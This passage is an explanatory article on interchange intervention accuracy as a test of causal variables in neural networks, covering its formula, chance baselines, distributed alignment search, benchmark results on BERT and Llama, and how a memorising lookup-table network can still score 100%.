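# Interchange intervention accuracy as a test of causal variables: what a high score shows and how it can mislead

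## What interchange intervention accuracy measures

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies which algorithms trained neural networks carry out. It tests claims of the form "this part of the network holds this variable". A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the values that part takes on a second input, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the claim is true. IIA is the share of input pairs for which it does. IIA is widely used. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it to grade methods for locating variables on all but one of its tasks, and the community competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) ran on that benchmark.

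### Internal states, high-level models and probes

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. The vector of activations at one point in this process is the network's internal state at that point. A language model has one such vector at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Anyone who has the network can print every activation, stop the computation partway, overwrite some of the numbers and let it continue, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

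A high-level model supplies candidate labels. It is a simple algorithm that researchers hypothesize the network implements, drawn as a graph with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z. It might first compute S1 = x + y and then add z, or it might add all three at once. Both algorithms give the same answer on every input, so no test of the network's ordinary behaviour can distinguish them. S1 is a causal variable of the two-step algorithm, an intermediate quantity that the researcher claims the network computes on the way from the inputs to the answer.

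A probe, a small separate model trained to predict x + y from the activations, can show that the network encodes S1 but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small adding network. Its three hidden units compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output layer multiplies them by 0, 1 and 0, so only the second unit affects the output. On the input (1, 3, 5), the hidden state is (4, 9, 5) and the output is 9. A probe can read x + y from the first unit without error, but deleting that unit would not change the network's output.

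The same gap appears in BERT, a language model that was not designed to demonstrate it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT on a task about logical relations between sentences, then probed it for the relation between two noun phrases. They detected that relation at nearly every location they probed. But when they swapped internal states, the method IIA is based on, they found only a few locations where the relation affected the answer.

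### One swap, worked through

To learn whether a site in the network matters, the researcher has to change it and watch the output. A Stanford AI Lab blog post explains the procedure using the three-number adder as an example. The hypothesis is that a site called L3 plays the role of S1.

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but replaces the value of a variable with the value it takes on another input, the source. In this example, the base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the high-level model computes S1 = 1 + 3 = 4 and outputs 4 + 5 = 9. On the source, it computes S1 = 4 + 5 = 9 and outputs 9 + 6 = 15. The intervention runs the model on the base again with S1 set to 9. The third number is still 5, so the output is 9 + 5 = 14.

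We then perform the corresponding intervention on the network. We run it on the source and record the activations at L3. Next, we run it on the base, replace only the L3 activations with the recorded ones, and let the later layers finish. If the network outputs 14, that is one piece of evidence that L3 holds S1.

An output of 9 means that the swap had no effect. An output of 15, the source's own answer, suggests that L3 carries the finished total. The pair is a good one because neither run outputs 14 without the swap. The network reaches 14 only by combining the source's first two numbers with the base's third.

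In the small network with the idle unit, overwriting the x + y unit changes the hidden state from (4, 9, 5) to (9, 9, 5), and the output stays at 9. Overwriting the middle unit gives 15, and overwriting the unit for z gives 9 again. None of the three interventions gives 14, although the network adds perfectly and a probe can decode x + y from its hidden state.

The researcher doesn't need to know how L3 encodes the number nine, because the swap copies whatever pattern is there. This makes the method practical for large models, whose encodings nobody can read. *MIB* runs the same kind of test on language models that add two-digit numbers, with the carried 1 as the variable. The base is 17 + 25, where the ones digits carry a 1, and the source is 30 + 47, where they carry nothing. With the carry set to 0, the high-level model outputs 32 instead of 42, and the language model should do the same.

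Many papers call this operation activation patching. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose to keep that name for the wider family of methods that overwrite activations, including with zeros or noise. An interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces on some real input.

### The formula

A single success proves little, so IIA averages over many pairs:

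$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b) = H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

$P$ is the set of base-source pairs in the test, and $|P|$ is the number of pairs. In each pair, $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. $N$ is the network, $L$ is the site, and $L(s)$ is the activations at $L$ when the network runs on $s$. $N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ when the activations at $L$ are replaced with $L(s)$. $H$ is the high-level model, $X$ is the variable, and $X(s)$ is its value on $s$. $H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)$ is the output $H$ predicts for $b$ when $X$ is set to $X(s)$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. In the example, $X$ is S1, $X(s)$ is 9, and the predicted output is 14.

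Published versions differ in small ways. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) sums over every possible pair of inputs. This is feasible for an adder of digits from 0 to 9, which has 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use a finite set of pairs and count a pair as a success only if the outputs match for every variable of the high-level model. *PLOT* (2026) lets the definition of "agree" depend on the task.

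A score computed on a sample of pairs has sampling error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers usually report the score without an error estimate, and shows that $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ random pairs are enough to put the measured score within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability $1-\delta$. For a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, this requires about 4,600 pairs. A thousand pairs give a margin of 4.3 points. The bound holds only if the researcher fixes the number of pairs beforehand rather than stopping when the score looks good.

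If base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note. More generally, a network that often gets the task wrong will usually get a low IIA even at the right site, because its mistakes count against the hypothesis. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) reports a test on 1,000 inputs that the language model Alpaca answered wrongly. IIA dropped a good deal but stayed far above the model's accuracy on those inputs, which was zero by construction. *MIB* discards every pair in which the network gets either input wrong. This separates failures of the explanation from failures at the task, but the score then describes only inputs the network gets right.

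### Causal abstraction and its graded version

IIA is a practical stand-in for causal abstraction, a stricter idea that relates a detailed model and a simple model of the same system. One can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result into the simple model's terms, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the simple model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states the condition that the two results should agree. If they agree for every intervention that has a translation, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

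Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in a form called constructive abstraction. The researcher assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable and sets the remaining neurons aside. For the adder, one group represents S1 and another represents the third number. If the network's output matches the prediction on every base-source pair for both groups, the two-step algorithm is an abstraction of the network. This can hold even if the network's wiring is much denser than the algorithm's graph. For example, z may have connections into L3, and the activations at L3 may even correlate with z, as long as swapping L3 never has the effect of swapping z.

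Since the relation is all or nothing, a single failed pair refutes it, and trained networks nearly always fail on some pairs. Geiger, Lu and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeds in both directions. For their best hypothesis about BERT, that set contained 383 of 1,000 examples. Most later work instead uses the average success rate across pairs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define approximate abstraction using a measure of similarity between outcomes, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities. IIA is the special case in which similarity is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. Because IIA compares only outputs, it does not detect a disagreement inside the network that leaves the output unchanged.

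An average can also hide a pattern in which inputs a hypothesis fails on. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate "(A and B) or C" for three true-or-false conditions. They tested the hypothesis that a certain site in the middle of the network held the final answer, and got an IIA of about 78%. The hypothesis worked on inputs where A and B were not both true. On those inputs the answer is the same as C, so a site that holds only C gives the same results as one that holds the answer. If the three conditions are independent coin flips, a site that held only C would score 81%. The site held C rather than the final answer, though the score made the original hypothesis look roughly correct.

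*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) gives the usual interpretation of the score: 100% is uncommon in practice, but the higher the IIA, the more confidently one can treat the high-level model as a stand-in for the network. Applying this interpretation requires knowing the score's baseline, which is not zero.

### The do-nothing score

Suppose the researcher swaps nothing at all. The adder then gives its ordinary answer, x + y + z. The high-level model predicts the source's first two numbers plus the base's third. These agree whenever the first two numbers have the same sum in base and source, as they do for (1, 3, 5) and (2, 2, 8). With random digits from 0 to 9, one pair of digits has the sum 0, two pairs have the sum 1, and so on up to ten pairs with the sum 9, after which the counts fall back to one pair with the sum 18. The chance that two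 random pairs have equal sums is

$$\frac{1^2+2^2+\dots+10^2+\dots+2^2+1^2}{100^2} = \frac{670}{10{,}000} = 6.7\%.$$

So the do-nothing score, the IIA with no swap, is 6.7% here. A site with no influence on the output gets exactly this score, whatever it contains. The network with the idle unit shows it, if one tests each hidden unit in turn for S1 over all million pairs:

| Unit overwritten | Output for base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) | IIA for S1 |
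|---|---|---|
| x + y (idle) | 9 | 6.7% |
| x + y + z | 15 | 10% |
| z (idle) | 9 | 6.7% |

The 10% in the middle row has a similar cause. Overwriting that unit makes the network give the source's answer, which matches the prediction whenever the base and source have the same third digit.

The do-nothing score is much higher for a variable with few values. If every change in the variable changes the output, the score is the sum of the squared probabilities of the variable's values. A yes-no variable that is "yes" half the time gives 50%, and one that is "yes" nine times in ten gives 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. The score is even higher when some changes in the variable don't affect the output. An IIA of 75% on a balanced yes-no variable may therefore mean that the swap worked on only half of the pairs where it should have changed the output.

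One remedy is to choose the pairs carefully. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call a pair impactful if the swap changes the high-level model's output, and they required at least one such pair in each set of examples they counted. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs whose predicted output differs from the original one, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero. With yes-no outputs, however, the predicted output is then always the opposite of the original, and any swap that flips the answer scores 100%, whether or not it carries the right value. A fair test also needs some pairs for which the answer should stay the same, with a separate score for them.

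Pairs also differ in how well they separate rival variables. *MIB* has a multiple-choice task in which a site might hold either the position of the right answer or its letter. If base and source differ in both position and letters, the two hypotheses predict different outputs. Swapping the position should yield the base's letter at the source's position, while swapping the letter should yield the source's letter. Pairs without that contrast would credit both hypotheses equally.

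### Distributed alignment search

So far a site has been a neuron or a group of neurons. But a network may well spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also helps encode other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first layer rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the two hidden activations add up to more than 1.8.

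We can test the claim that the first neuron holds p with (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. Setting p to true makes the high-level model predict "true". The network's hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Overwriting the base's first neuron with the source's value gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network outputs "false" and the swap fails. The swap succeeds if we first rotate both hidden states back by 20 degrees. This undoes what the first layer did, so the base becomes (0, 1) and the source becomes (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), which rotates forward to (0.60, 1.28). The sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

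This example has only sixteen base-source pairs, few enough to check them all. Intervening on the rotated coordinate gives the correct answer on all sixteen. Intervening on the neuron does so on fifteen, an IIA of 94%, but making no intervention would do so on twelve, or 75%. On the four pairs where the answer should change, intervening on the neuron gives the correct answer on three. Someone who saw only the 94% would think the neuron was almost the right site.

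In that network the correct rotation was known from the weights. For a trained network nobody knows it, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it. The researcher fixes a place in the network, where the internal state has $n$ numbers, and a number $k$ of coordinates to give to the variable. DAS then goes through these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the internal states $h_b$ and $h_s$.
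2. Multiply both by a rotation matrix $R$, which starts out random. This expresses the same states in new coordinates.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and keep the other $n-k$.
4. Multiply by the inverse of $R$ to get back to ordinary activations, put these in the place of $h_b$, and let the network finish.
5. Compare the network's output probabilities with the output that the high-level model predicts, and adjust $R$ slightly so that the predicted output becomes more probable.

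The procedure repeats over many pairs. Only $R$ changes, while the network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ using a smooth measure of error, because a count of right and wrong answers gives no gradient. The swap moves the base's state towards the source's along $k$ directions and leaves it unchanged along all others. On trained networks, the method has found alignments with an IIA of 100% where a search over groups of neurons found none with an IIA close to that.

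DAS searches for the rotation that makes the swaps succeed, and their success is then used as evidence for the hypothesis, so IIA is both the target of the search and the test of its result. Choosing 64 directions in a state of 768 numbers, the size of BERT's, means fitting 64 × 704, or about 45,000, free parameters. At a minimum, IIA should be scored on pairs that weren't used in the search.

### What the researcher chooses

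An IIA score from DAS depends on four choices the experimenter makes. One is the site, which is the layer and token position. A low score is evidence against the variable only at that site, because the network may represent it elsewhere. For most of its tasks, *MIB* tries a few token positions at every layer and reports both the best layer's score and the average across layers, which can differ widely.

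The swap replaces only part of the variable if the number of coordinates $k$ is too small, and it copies other information from the source if $k$ is too large. At $k = n$, it copies the source's whole state. A variant called boundless DAS learns $k$ along with the rotation.

The distribution of pairs determines both the do-nothing score and what the claim is about. In Asiaee's example, a test swaps each of several high-level variables with probability p. At p = 0.1 most variables keep their base values and the test is mild, while at p = 0.5 it is much more severe. The two scores measure different quantities, so neither is the better estimate.

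The last item is the class of alignment maps, which are invertible functions that re-express the internal state in new coordinates, as the rotation does in DAS. Restricting the class to rotations, or to linear maps more generally, assumes that networks store variables along straight directions. Some researchers doubt this and allow curved maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain that a network counts as implementing an algorithm, relative to a class of maps, if some map in the class makes all the swaps come out right. A larger class can only make such a map easier to find, so a score of 100% is a weaker finding when the search had more maps to choose from.

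## A case where the test works: nested equality and entailment

Rotations are a narrow enough class of maps that a hypothesis can fail even when gradient descent optimizes the rotation to make it succeed. The clearest demonstration is in the 2023 paper that introduced DAS. Geiger and colleagues wrote several high-level models for each of two tasks, one for a small network trained from scratch and one for BERT, and compared the IIA of these high-level models.

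### Nested equality

The network receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and must classify whether the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) have the same relation, that is, whether (w = x) = (y = z). The answer is yes for (A, A, B, B), where the objects in each pair are equal, and for (A, B, C, D), where the objects in each pair differ. It is no for (A, B, C, C), where only the second pair is equal. Psychologists use the task to test reasoning about relations in people and chimpanzees.

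The networks had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. Each object was a list of random numbers. The test questions used objects absent from training, so a network could not answer them by memorizing objects. The networks answered every test question correctly.

Geiger and colleagues compared three high-level models. The first computes whether w equals x and whether y equals z, then compares the two results. The second computes only whether w equals x and leaves the rest to the last step. The third stores w and does all the comparisons in the last step. All three solve the task perfectly, but they can give different answers after a swap. Take (A, A, B, C) as the base, where the answer is no, and (D, D, E, F) as the source. Swapping in the source's first relation replaces "same" with "same", so the answer should stay no. Swapping in the source's first object turns the base into (D, A, B, C), where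 neither pair matches, so the answer should become yes.

Each score is the best of three DAS runs, with half of the layer's directions given to each variable. The first figure in each cell is for 16 neurons per layer and the second is for 32.

| High-level model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both relations | 100% / 99% | 57% / 67% | 50% / 53% |
| First relation only | 90% / 99% | 56% / 65% | 50% / 50% |
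| First object only | 52% / 49% | 53% / 55% | 51% / 52% |

If a pair matches half the time, an intervention that does nothing scores 50%. The first-object model stays close to that, even though DAS had just as many directions and optimized them for this hypothesis, so a hypothesis can fail the test. The first-relation model doesn't really compete with the two-relation model, because a network that computes both relations also computes the first one, and swapping that relation alone has the same predicted effect in both models.

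The published scores are for the same pairs used to find the rotation. That would normally be a serious flaw, but overfitting is unlikely here because a rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters and was fitted to 640,000 pairs.

By layer 3, even the correct hypothesis scores only 50%. The network has probably merged the two relations into an answer by then, and no rotation can separate them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) repeats the experiment with linear maps and reports a similar decline with depth, which disappears when the maps are allowed to be non-linear.

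Without the rotation, the right hypothesis would have scored poorly. Geiger and colleagues also tried blocks of neighbouring neurons, and the best block in layer 1 scored 60%. Replacing the learned rotation with the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 73%. The block search covered only a small fraction of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32.

The winning site might store w and x themselves rather than the relation "w equals x". It would still pass the test for that relation, because copying both objects also copies the relation between them. To check this, Geiger and colleagues froze the rotation they had found for the first relation and searched within those directions for the first object. This second search scored only 50 or 51%, so the directions that carry the relation no longer carry the object, at least in a form that a rotation can isolate.

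### Entailment in BERT

In the second task, each example has two sentences that differ in one word, and the network decides whether the first entails the second. If a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. About half the examples contain a negation.

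The high-level model has two yes-no variables, one for whether there is a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. It outputs the second variable, reversed if there is a negation. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT until it solved the task perfectly, then ran DAS on the state of a single token, the marker at the start of the input from which the classifier reads the answer. With 256 of the 768 directions for each variable, the best of three runs gave these scores:

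| High-level model | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation and entailment | 67% | 100% | 86% |
| Entailment only | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Identity of one word | 88% | 96% | 88% |

The 100% in the top row is weaker evidence than the 100% for nested equality, partly because a competing model that stores one of the two words and leaves the rest to the last step scores 96% at the same layer. The search also had much more freedom, since choosing two separate sets of 256 directions out of 768 means fitting about 197,000 parameters, here to 24,000 pairs. The published scores are again for pairs that the search used.

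The nine published scores for blocks of neurons are identical to those for nested equality, apparently because of a copying error, so they are not a useful comparison. The nearest assignment of whole neurons scored about 50%.

The second search also gave a different result. Inside the directions for entailment, it found the identity of the word with an IIA of up to 98%. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the site holds a "data structure" containing the two words, which had looked like a representation of entailment. Both hypotheses pass because copying the two words also copies whether one entails the other. The perfect score showed that the site carries enough information to determine the entailment relation and that the later layers use it, but not that BERT had already computed the relation.

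### Random weights and wrong hypotheses

These scores would mean little if DAS could get them from any network of the same shape. Geiger and colleagues checked this for nested equality by running DAS on networks with random, untrained weights, which perform the task at chance. DAS could not raise IIA in small networks, but IIA rose gradually as they made the hidden layers much wider than the 16-number input. Shengwei Ming (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, gives the highest IIA in that experiment as 64%, for a hidden layer 256 times as wide as the input, or about 4,100 neurons.

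A very wide random layer contains thousands of random mixtures of the inputs. By chance, some of them vary with the relation and also influence the output, and the search can combine them. Geiger and colleagues took the result as reassuring, since DAS could not build an entirely new behaviour out of random structure, while Ming finds it worrying. Both reactions seem fair. An accuracy of 64% is far below 100%, but the network cannot do the task at all, so every point above 50% comes from the search.

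Geiger and colleagues did not run this control on their BERT entailment result, which Ming calls the flagship of causal interpretability. Ming ran it after first repeating the original experiment at layer 9 with 256 directions. Three random seeds gave an IIA of 89.2%, 87.2% and 95.2%. The best is near the published 100%, and Ming attributes the gap to small differences in data sampling or tokenization. Because the scores vary by eight points, reporting only the best of the three runs would make the method look better than it typically is.

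With random weights throughout BERT, DAS reached 36.0% with 64 directions, 38.5% with 128 and 39.3% with 256, so adding directions barely helped. Scores below 50% are odd for a balanced yes-no task, and probably result from how they were calculated. Ming reports task performance as F1. When F1 is averaged over the two answers, a network that always gives the same answer scores 33.3%, which is exactly the figure Ming lists for the randomized networks. If the IIA calculation averages in the same way, a score of 39% means that the network's output hardly changes, whatever the swap.

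Ming then randomized the trained network from the top down, one layer at a time. BERT's layers are numbered 0 to 11.

| Weights randomized so far | Task F1 | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| Classifier | 76.0% | 94.7% |
| + layer 11 | 33.3% | 68.2% |
| + layer 10 | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| + layer 9 (the site) | 33.3% | 55.1% |
| + layer 8 | 33.3% | 51.7% |
| + layer 7 | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| + layers 6 to 0, one by one | 33.3% | 32.8% to 41.6% |
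| + input embeddings (everything) | 33.3% | 33.9% |

IIA depends on what the network has learned, both at the intervention site and in the layers that take input from it. Some explanation methods lack this dependence. Ming cites a 2018 study of image classifiers in which one method of highlighting important pixels produced much the same picture after the upper layers were randomized.

In the second row, where the classifier is random, the network's own F1 falls to 76%, yet IIA stays near 95%. In the third row, layer 11 is randomized as well and the network no longer does the task, but IIA is still 68%. Ming takes the second row as a sign that the causal structure lies in the representations and not in the readout. But IIA should describe what the network does, and in both rows the network performs better with the swaps than without them. Part of the score probably comes from the search finding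 directions that happen to push the output toward the right answer.

The last control kept the trained weights and changed the hypothesis. Ming shuffled the predicted outputs among the pairs, which gave an IIA of 50.7%, and in another run replaced negation and entailment with two random yes-no labels per example, which gave 50.3%. No method could do better than about 50% on new pairs, because there is no pattern to learn. The error that DAS minimized in training is more informative. It fell to 77 for the right hypothesis but stayed at 680 for the shuffled outputs and 2,373 for the random labels. DAS therefore failed to fit either false hypothesis even on its training data, which is somewhat reassuring because its 197,000 parameters might have been enough to do so.

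Ming says that these models were all obviously wrong, and that plausible but wrong ones would make a stronger test. The 2023 experiments include one plausible but wrong model for each task. Its IIA differed from the right model's by nearly 50 points for nested equality and by four points for entailment.

### How MIB compares methods

*MIB* instead fixes the high-level models and the base-source pairs, and varies the search method. Its variable-finding track has five tasks: multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, multiple-choice questions about school science, two-digit addition, facts about cities, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The last task uses an error measure instead of IIA. The language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark keeps one set of test examples private so that nobody can tune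 a method to them.

The city task shows how the choice of pairs can reveal when a swap changes too much. Its variables are a city's country, continent and language. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute being swapped, so the answer should change to the source city's. The other half ask about a different attribute, so the answer should stay the same. A swap that replaces everything about the city gets only the first half right, and one that replaces nothing gets only the second half right, so both score about 50%.

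*MIB* compares five methods. The crudest swaps the whole internal state. Three others learn a mask that selects which coordinates to swap. The coordinates are neurons in one method, principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) in another, and the features of a sparse autoencoder in the third. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses activations as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The fifth method is DAS. The table gives the IIA for Llama 3.1 at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets. The first two columns are from the questions about colours and the last two are from the city task.

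| Method | Answer letter | Answer position | Continent | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% (94%) | 91% (77%) | 83% (75%) | 64% (58%) |
| Mask over neurons | 100% (86%) | 73% (66%) | 80% (68%) | 59% (53%) |
| Mask over principal components | 99% (65%) | 74% (53%) | 74% (62%) | 54% (48%) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 99% (80%) | 65% (58%) | 72% (64%) | 57% (50%) |
| Whole state | 100% (77%) | 68% (46%) | 62% (53%) | 53% (47%) |

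The first column barely distinguishes the methods at the best layer. Near the end of the network, copying the whole state copies the source's answer, so every method gets close to 100%. The position of the answer is a harder target, because the swap must preserve the base's letters. DAS beats the whole-state swap by 23 points on position but by only 11 on a city's country, where its 64% is not far above what a swap with no effect would score.

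*MIB* concludes that DAS is the best method overall and that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool at the time, do no better than plain neurons. Only DAS uses the high-level model to build its coordinates, so *MIB* treats it as a target for the other methods. DAS isn't the best on every task. On the science questions, a mask over the neurons of Gemma 2, a smaller model, scores 99% on the answer letter at the best layer, against 94% for DAS. No method did well on the carried digit in addition problems.

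The competition that followed raised several of these numbers. One team entered two variants of DAS that add a non-linear step to the training. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives their best scores for Llama 3.1 as 79% for country (DAS had 64%), 89% for continent (83%) and 79% for language (70%). Ranking by IIA alone does not show whether a method found the variable in the model or learned it during training. The organizers were cautious about the gains and asked for more controls, because a flexible enough method might learn the variable.

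### Tracing a computation in Llama

Researchers now use IIA alongside other methods. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had found that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so Llama might get from August to February by moving around it.

They ran DAS for three variables: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. They intervened at the last token of the question, after every sublayer of the network. Suppose the base question is which month comes two months after April, and the source question is which month comes six months after October. Swapping in the source's starting month should make the model output December, two months after October.

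Just before the MLP, the block of neurons that forms the second half of layer 18, the starting month and the number to add both had an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the score for the starting month fell by about 80 points, and from there the score for the resulting month rose to 100%. Questions about weekdays and hours gave similar curves, although DAS was trained separately for each. The score is useful here because of where it rises and falls, since a search with enough freedom to find any variable anywhere would have given a flat line.

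But the 100% for the resulting month doesn't show whether Llama computes February at layer 18 or the plain sum 6 + 8 = 14, which later layers turn into February. Both possibilities predict the same result for every swap between two questions about months. To separate them, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant directions from a question about months into an ordinary addition prompt. If the site held only February, August plus six and January plus one would give the same result. Instead the model tended to output the sum, so 3 and 15 stayed distinct although both mean March. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of swaps, counting outputs that were too high by exactly 100, and it never output a month. Even for questions that Llama had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the swap produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model can often add the numbers and then fail to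 convert the total into a month.

They also found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that write strongly into the directions DAS found for the sum. Setting those neurons to zero cut Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other MLP neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. This supports the location DAS picked out, and it doesn't rely on IIA because turning neurons off involves no learned rotation. The account covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how Llama turns 14 into February.

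## The lookup table: a network that memorises and still scores 100%

BERT's entailment site scored 100% although it seemed to hold two words rather than the relation between them. A network that has memorised every answer is a more extreme case. It never adds two digits, yet the site where it stores the first two digits gets an IIA of 100% for their sum.

### A network that looks up its answers

The network below is an illustration built by hand, not a trained one. It solves the addition task with 1,000 inputs (x, y, z). Each digit enters as ten numbers, nine of them 0 and one of them 1, and the position of the 1 marks the digit. The first layer has 100 units, one for each digit pair (x, y). The unit for (4, 5) computes

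$$\max(0,\; x_4 + y_5 - 1),$$

where $x_4$ is 1 if the first digit is 4, and $y_5$ is 1 if the second digit is 5. The result is 1 for that digit pair and 0 for the other 99. These 100 units are the site L. Ten more units copy z.

The second layer is the lookup table. It has 1,000 units, one for each combination of a digit pair and a third digit. Each unit connects to one of 28 outputs, which represent the totals from 0 to 27. The unit for (4, 5) followed by 5 connects to the output for 14. Whoever made that connection had to know that 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, but the network looks up the total without adding the digits.

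In the same swap as before, the base is (1, 3, 5) and the source is (4, 5, 6). Copying L from the source turns off the unit for (1, 3) and turns on the unit for (4, 5). The third digit is still 5, so the network finds the entry for (4, 5, 5) and outputs 14, as the high-level model predicts.

The same thing happens for all million base-source pairs:

$$N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b) = N(x_s, y_s, z_b) = x_s + y_s + z_b = H_{S1\leftarrow S1(s)}(b)$$

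The first step holds because L depends only on x and y, while z reaches the table by another route. The swap therefore has the same effect as running the network on a hybrid input, here (4, 5, 5). The second step holds because the network gets all 1,000 inputs right, hybrids included. So IIA for S1 is the network's ordinary accuracy on hybrid inputs, regardless of how the network gets its answers. Even if we chose the first two digits of the input as the site, IIA for their sum would be 100% in any network that adds correctly.

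Comparing the score with its baseline doesn't help, since the do-nothing score is still 6.7%. Trying other layers doesn't help either. IIA is 100% at the input and at L, and it falls to 10% when the whole second layer is swapped, because the network then gives the source's own answer. That drop shows where z is combined with the other two digits, but the scores don't show any point where x and y are added.

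### How 100 codes become 19 sums

The high score is accurate because the two-step algorithm is a causal abstraction of this network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues break abstraction down into three operations: ignoring some variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Here, we ignore the 1,000 table units and merge the 100 units of L into one variable with 100 possible values, or codes. Then we merge the codes into 19 groups, one for each sum from 0 to 18. The group for 9 contains ten codes, from (0, 9) to (9, 0), while the groups for 0 and 18 contain one each.

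Merging codes is legitimate only if they have the same effect on everything downstream. The codes for (4, 5) and (3, 6) do, because their rows in the table both list the answers 9 to 18. A network that adds x and y before L has the same state at L for both pairs, while the table network has a different state for each, and only the table's connections to the outputs treat them alike. IIA compares outputs, which come after the merging in both networks, so both score 100%.

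In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger, Wu and colleagues write that abstraction guarantees that the mechanism of each high-level variable is "a faithful rendering" of the mechanisms at its site. In the table network, this means that any two digits produce a code from the group that addition would pick, not that the first layer adds.

### Control without computation

The score supports the claim that we can control L as if it held the sum x + y. For example, if we put any of the seven codes for 12 into L, the network will output 12 + z for every z. But the score doesn't support the claim that the network has computed the sum by the time it reaches L, and this network has not.

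Some philosophers of computation would say the first claim is enough for the network to count as implementing the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation as causal abstraction after a permitted change of coordinates, because this guarantees control over every intervention the high-level model describes. By that definition the table network implements two-step addition, even without a change of coordinates. But they also hold that a true claim of implementation may explain little. People usually want an explanation to give them some idea of what the system will do on inputs they haven't tried, and for that it matters how the system carries out the algorithm.

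IIA was arguably never meant to show which method a network uses to compute a variable. Similarly, a test of the claim "this part of the program sorts the list" can't tell one sorting method from another, because both return the same sorted list. To test for a particular method, a researcher has to include its intermediate steps in the high-level model and find a site for each. But "x + y" is easy to read as a description of a process, and a reader who sees 100% beside a node labelled with a plus sign will probably think the network adds there.

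The control also has limits that the test can't reveal. L has no code for a sum of 25, because no two digits add up to 25. If a network stored the sum as the size of one activation, we could set that activation to 25 and might get a sensible answer. Interchange interventions don't test this, because they only use activations that real inputs produce.

### Tasks that only memory can solve

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind asked whether a network that has only memorised its answers has any meaningful intermediate variables to find. The question arose from the team's work on Pythia 2.8B, a language model. They had traced its recall of 1,500 athletes' sports to five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, but couldn't work out how those layers did it.

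They start by defining a pure memorisation task as one in which known examples don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing which team LeBron James plays for is little help in guessing Donovan Mitchell's. They call a feature that many inputs share a macrofeature, and a feature specific to one input or a few closely related ones a microfeature. A pure memorisation task has no macrofeatures that help with the answer, because a helpful one would let the network generalise. The network may still represent unhelpful ones, such as "the first name is George". Everything else in its intermediate states is some combination of microfeatures, for example 3 for LeBron James plus 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on through the list.

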